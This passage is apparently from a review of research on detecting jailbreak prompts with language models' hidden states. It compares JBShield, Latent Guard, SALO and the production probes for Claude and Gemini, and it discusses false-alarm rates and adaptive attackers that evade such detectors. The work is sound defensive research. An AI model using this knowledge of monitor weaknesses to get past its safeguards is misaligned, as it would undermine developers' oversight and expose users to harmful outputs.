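The test set should contain hard benign prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones, and human raters should check the labels. The prompts should come from collections that were not used to compute the vector, choose its layer or set its threshold. Reporting both AUROC and accuracy at that threshold would show whether a failure comes from how the vector ranks prompts or only from where the threshold is set.

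A vector computed partly from role-play prompts may respond to role-play rather than to harm, so researchers should leave out one type of jailbreak at a time when computing the vector, then test it on that type. Leaving out individual prompts isn't enough if many share a template.

Researchers also have to check which prompts each model obeys, because a list of prompts that worked on one model is an unreliable guide to which prompts another will obey, even if both learned from the same data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training and measured how often each failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The pattern of failures across prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies from the same initial training run, but only 0.811 between models whose initial runs used the same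 data and different random seeds.

The last control is harmless content inside the same jailbreak text, which Zhang and colleagues used for role-play. With plain versions of both requests as well, researchers can compare two differences in the average harm score:

- plain harmful − plain harmless;
- harmful in jailbreak text − harmless in the same text.

Suppose plain prompts average 4 when the request is harmful and 1 when it is harmless, and the jailbreak versions average 8 and 5. The jailbreak text raises both averages by 4, but the harmful request still adds 3, so the harm signal is intact. If the jailbreak versions instead averaged 5.5 and 5, the harmful request would add only 0.5. Harmful jailbreak prompts would still score higher than plain harmful ones, and a detector might flag all of them, but most of their score would come from the jailbreak text.

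## Detectors built on the vectors, and how they hold up

A detector can work if harm can be decoded from the hidden states, whether or not the model uses that information. It can even rely on the jailbreak text around a request, as long as it flags harmful prompts and lets harmless ones through. A good detector is therefore useful to developers, but it is only indirect evidence that the model recognises harm.

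### From a score to a decision

Zhang and colleagues' detector, JBShield, gives each prompt a toxic score and a jailbreak score. Both are cosine similarities with a stored vector. It flags the prompt as a jailbreak if

toxic score ≥ T₁ and jailbreak score ≥ T₂.

A plain harmful request should pass only the first threshold, and a harmless request inside role-play only the second.

To set the thresholds, JBShield uses 30 benign, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts. It picks the value of T₁ with the highest Youden's J, which is

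J = share of harmful prompts flagged − share of benign prompts flagged.

Suppose a threshold of 0.3 flags 29 of the 30 harmful prompts and 3 of the 30 benign ones, so J is 0.87. A threshold of 0.4 flags 28 harmful prompts and no benign ones, so J is 0.93 and 0.4 is the better threshold under the rule. The same calculation on jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones gives T₂.

The procedure uses only 30 benign prompts, so one false alarm is a rate of 3.3 per cent. That is too few prompts to distinguish a detector that wrongly flags 1 benign prompt in 100 from one that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000.

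Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, flags a prompt if its harmfulness score at the end of the instruction is positive. Computing the two reference averages requires 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts but no jailbreak examples. Both detectors use hidden states that the model computes anyway, so they add little computation and can give a result before the model starts its reply.

### JBShield's reported accuracy

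JBShield averaged an accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.94 across nine jailbreak types and five models. But Zhang and colleagues calibrated the detector for each type on 30 jailbreak prompts of that type, and a developer facing a new kind of jailbreak would have no such examples.

They also calibrated the detector on one type and tested it on another, using Mistral 7B. In most cases accuracy stayed above 0.84 and F1 above 0.86. The exception was prompts that give indirect hints, where accuracy was around 0.75 and F1 fell below 0.2.

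Those last two figures can't both come from a balanced test set, which Zhang and colleagues say they used. On a set of 100 jailbreak and 100 benign prompts, a detector with an accuracy of 0.75 gets 150 right. At least 50 of those must be jailbreak prompts, so its F1 score can't be lower than 0.67. An unbalanced set could explain the figures. With 20 jailbreak prompts and 800 benign ones, a detector that caught every jailbreak but also flagged a quarter of the benign prompts would have an accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 score of 0.17.

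The comparison with other detectors has a similar problem. On a balanced set, a detector that flags nothing is right about every benign prompt, so its accuracy should be 0.50. Yet many of JBShield's rivals have a listed accuracy of 0.00. For these rivals, "accuracy" seems to mean the share of jailbreak prompts caught. The figures for Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, fit this reading. On user-shared jailbreaks for Mistral 7B, its accuracy is 0.68 and its F1 score 0.81, which is what a detector would get if it caught 68 per cent of the jailbreaks and raised no false alarms:

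2 × 0.68 ÷ (1 + 0.68) = 0.81.

On a balanced set, such a detector would have an accuracy of 0.84, equal to the figure listed for JBShield on the same prompts. Llama Guard's average would also rise from 0.62 to 0.81. JBShield would still be ahead on average, but by 0.14 instead of 0.33. The F1 scores, 0.94 for JBShield and 0.75 for Llama Guard, are probably a fairer comparison.

A smaller test gives better evidence about recognition. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 user-shared jailbreak prompts that all five models had obeyed, used 30 for calibration and tested the detector on the other 70, where its accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.88. JBShield flags a prompt only if the toxic concept is active, so the concept must have been active in most of these prompts even though every model complied. The test included no harmless requests inside the same jailbreak text, so it is less clear what activated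 the concept.

### Latent Guard and Llama Guard

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters, on jailbreak prompts that each model had obeyed and harmless prompts that it had wrongly refused. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly, first by Latent Guard and then by Llama Guard.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasion | Template | Harmless but refused |
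|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100, 100 | 41.6, 0 | 100, 76.0 | 100, 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0, 99.2 | 65.0, 6.8 | 100, 50.0 | 78.5, 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100, 97.8 | 75.0, 17.8 | 53.5, 91.4 | 91.6, 50.0 |

Latent Guard scored clearly higher on persuasion prompts in all three models. It scored lower on suffix prompts in Llama 3 and much lower on template prompts in Qwen2. On plain harmful prompts that the models had accepted, it scored higher in both Llama models and slightly lower in Qwen2 (54.6 per cent against 59.4).

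Llama Guard missed every persuasion prompt that Llama 2 obeyed. Because it reads only the text, the friendly wording may have misled it. The rewritten requests may also have actually been milder, in which case some of the detections credited to Latent Guard would be false alarms.

The last column shows that Latent Guard also did better on harmless prompts, so its advantage didn't come only from flagging more prompts. But each model had refused these harmless prompts, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate for everyday requests.

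### Why the false-alarm rate matters

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts understates how often a detector's alarms would be wrong in use, because most requests are harmless. Llorente-Saguer's harm direction caught 79.7 per cent of harmful prompts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, then out of a million requests the detector would catch 797 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of its 10,787 alarms, 797, or about 7 per cent, would be correct.

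In general, if a share p of requests is harmful,

share of alarms that are correct = p × detection rate ÷ (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate).

The table keeps the detection rate at 79.7 per cent and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7% |
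| 0.1% | 999 | 44% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 61% |

If 1 per cent of requests are harmful, catching all of them would raise the share of correct alarms only from 7 to 9 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching the fifth of harmful prompts that the detector misses. Youden's J gives the false-alarm rate and the miss rate equal weight, so a threshold that maximises it could be a poor choice for a public assistant.

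The effect of a false alarm depends on what the system does with flagged requests. If it refuses them all, it wrongly refuses almost 10,000 people in a million. If it sends them to a slower, more accurate classifier, the developer pays for a second check on about 1 per cent of traffic.

### When attackers know the defence

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that attackers who knew the defence succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time on average on Llama 3 8B, where the original JBShield paper had reported no successes.

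The toxic signal can therefore fall below the detector's threshold while the model still complies. When the signal persists in ordinary jailbreak prompts, this may be partly because nobody designed those prompts to reduce it, so a developer can't assume that it will also persist in new jailbreaks.

A low score on one vector doesn't show that the model has lost all information about harm. JBShield reads the toxic concept from one token at one layer. Derya and Sunar measured a refusal-direction signal in the prompts that got past JBShield. At layer 18, the signal lay between its usual values for harmless and harmful prompts, but by layer 32 it had moved towards the harmful values.

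### Following the signal across layers

Derya and Sunar built a detector around this pattern. It measures the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then computes how far these numbers are from their averages for harmless prompts and for plain harmful prompts:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

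Here f is the prompt's list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for one group, and Σ is that group's covariance matrix. The formula gives the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the prompt is from the group's average relative to the group's spread. With one number instead of 15, a gap of 0.2 would be a distance of 2 if the group's standard deviation were 0.1, but 0.5 if it were 0.4. The detector flags a prompt if it is far from both groups, so calibration needs no jailbreak examples.

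The detector caught all 164 prompts from the re-examination at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and 81.1 per cent of them when the rate was set to 1 per cent. On 50 prompts from each of JBShield's nine jailbreak types, it caught every prompt of five types, including the translated and encoded ones. It caught fewer of the role-play prompts (72 per cent) and automatically rephrased prompts (58 per cent). Attackers who knew how the detector worked succeeded 7 per cent of the time. All these results come from Llama 3 8B.

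This is strictly a detector of unusual prompts. By design, it should let a plain harmful request through, because such a request is close to the harmful group. Its perfect scores on translated and encoded prompts may show only that these prompts look nothing like the English ones in the calibration set. Testing harmless requests in the same languages and encodings would show how many it wrongly flags.

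In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal in the tokens of the request itself. Using 40 pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", they copied hidden states from the harmful prompt into the harmless one. In Qwen2.5 3B, this caused refusals most reliably at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, at the tokens just after it. The effect was weaker at later tokens and recovered only partly at the last one. A detector that reads only the last token may therefore miss the signal where it is strongest.

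An optimised suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the hidden states the model has already computed for the request. If the rest of the prompt is unchanged, any harm signal at those tokens must be exactly the same as in the plain request. This argument is stronger than any similarity score, but it doesn't show that the model uses the signal later, and it doesn't apply to jailbreaks that reword the request or put text before it.

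Hu and colleagues' detector, SALO, scans a block of layers and tokens with small filters, each covering three adjacent layers and two to five tokens. For each filter, it keeps the strongest response anywhere in the prompt. They trained it on about 5,500 ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, after removing those labelled as jailbreaks. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage that a linear probe caught and the second is the percentage that SALO caught.

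| Model | Plain harmful | Optimised suffix | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0, 99.0 | 82.9, 88.3 | 99.2, 98.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7, 99.0 | 71.0, 96.5 | 32.0, 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4, 98.3 | 64.2, 85.4 | 98.8, 100 |

When Hu and colleagues averaged the filters' responses instead of keeping the strongest, detection of role-play prompts on Llama fell from 100 per cent to zero. The signal seems to occupy a few tokens, so averaging dilutes it.

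Without a defence, Mistral resisted only 3.2 per cent of the role-play prompts, so SALO's result on them means that it found a signal in nearly all the prompts the model obeyed. But role-play with harmless content also activated JBShield's toxic concept in an earlier version of Mistral 7B, so SALO might be responding to the role-play too. Hu and colleagues set SALO's threshold on XSTest, which contains no elaborate role-play.

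Hu and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, which are harder to classify than everyday requests. They expect a negligible rate in ordinary use but don't report measuring it. In a test with attackers who knew the defence, SALO still caught 84.3 per cent of prompts, and 7 per cent of the attacks produced harmful answers. Many of the prompts it missed no longer made sense as harmful requests. They warn that SALO may miss encoded prompts that the model fails to decode, because a model can't recognise harm in text it doesn't understand.

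### Probes in deployed assistants

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published work on probes for their commercial models, which face far more varied requests than a laboratory test set. The probes target one area of misuse, so they don't measure harm in general.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe combines hidden states from every layer and updates its score at each token of the prompt and of the reply as the model writes it. If the score is high enough, a separate language model also classifies the exchange, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores.

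In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks. The probe alone did almost as well against recorded jailbreaks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than either alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two language-model classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

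Cunningham and colleagues then ran the full system for a month in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate was only about a twentieth of the rate in the calculation above. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had flagged slightly less, 0.036 per cent, but needed about eight times as much computation.

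Paid red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They found no method that got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

This is good evidence that hidden states help detect misuse in a large commercial model. It doesn't show that Claude recognises harm in a jailbreak prompt before answering, because the probe also runs on the reply and may be triggered by harmful text the model has already written.

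Google DeepMind's probes process only the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table shows what percentage of attacks several detectors missed and what percentage of harmless security questions they flagged.

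| Detector | Attacks in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Narrative jailbreaks | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

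The detectors in the first two rows use the same kind of linear probe and differ only in how they combine token scores. Averaging over the whole prompt missed 70.5 per cent of known jailbreaks, while taking the highest running average missed 3 per cent. So a linear probe could detect signs of an attack in the hidden states of most jailbreaks that averaging missed. A study that used only the average might have concluded that the model's hidden states didn't represent the harm.

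The second detector also raises many false alarms on some kinds of harmless text, flagging 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Its high scores may partly reflect the topic, which would make them weak evidence that the model recognises harm. The selected probe, which computes weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest, flagged only 11.5 per cent of those conversations.

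The narrative jailbreaks are the most relevant to whether models recognise harm in prompts they obey. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them by placing each request in a story, and an automatic grader checked that the target model's answers were harmful. The selected probe detected 57.5 per cent of them. It may have missed the other 42.5 per cent because the model did not recognise the harm, or because the probe could not detect that recognition. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many when asked to classify the prompts, which suggests that at least some of the probe's misses were due to the probe itself.

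Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified only the roughly 8 per cent of prompts that the probe was unsure about. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They report that such a combination can outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini, but they caution that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.
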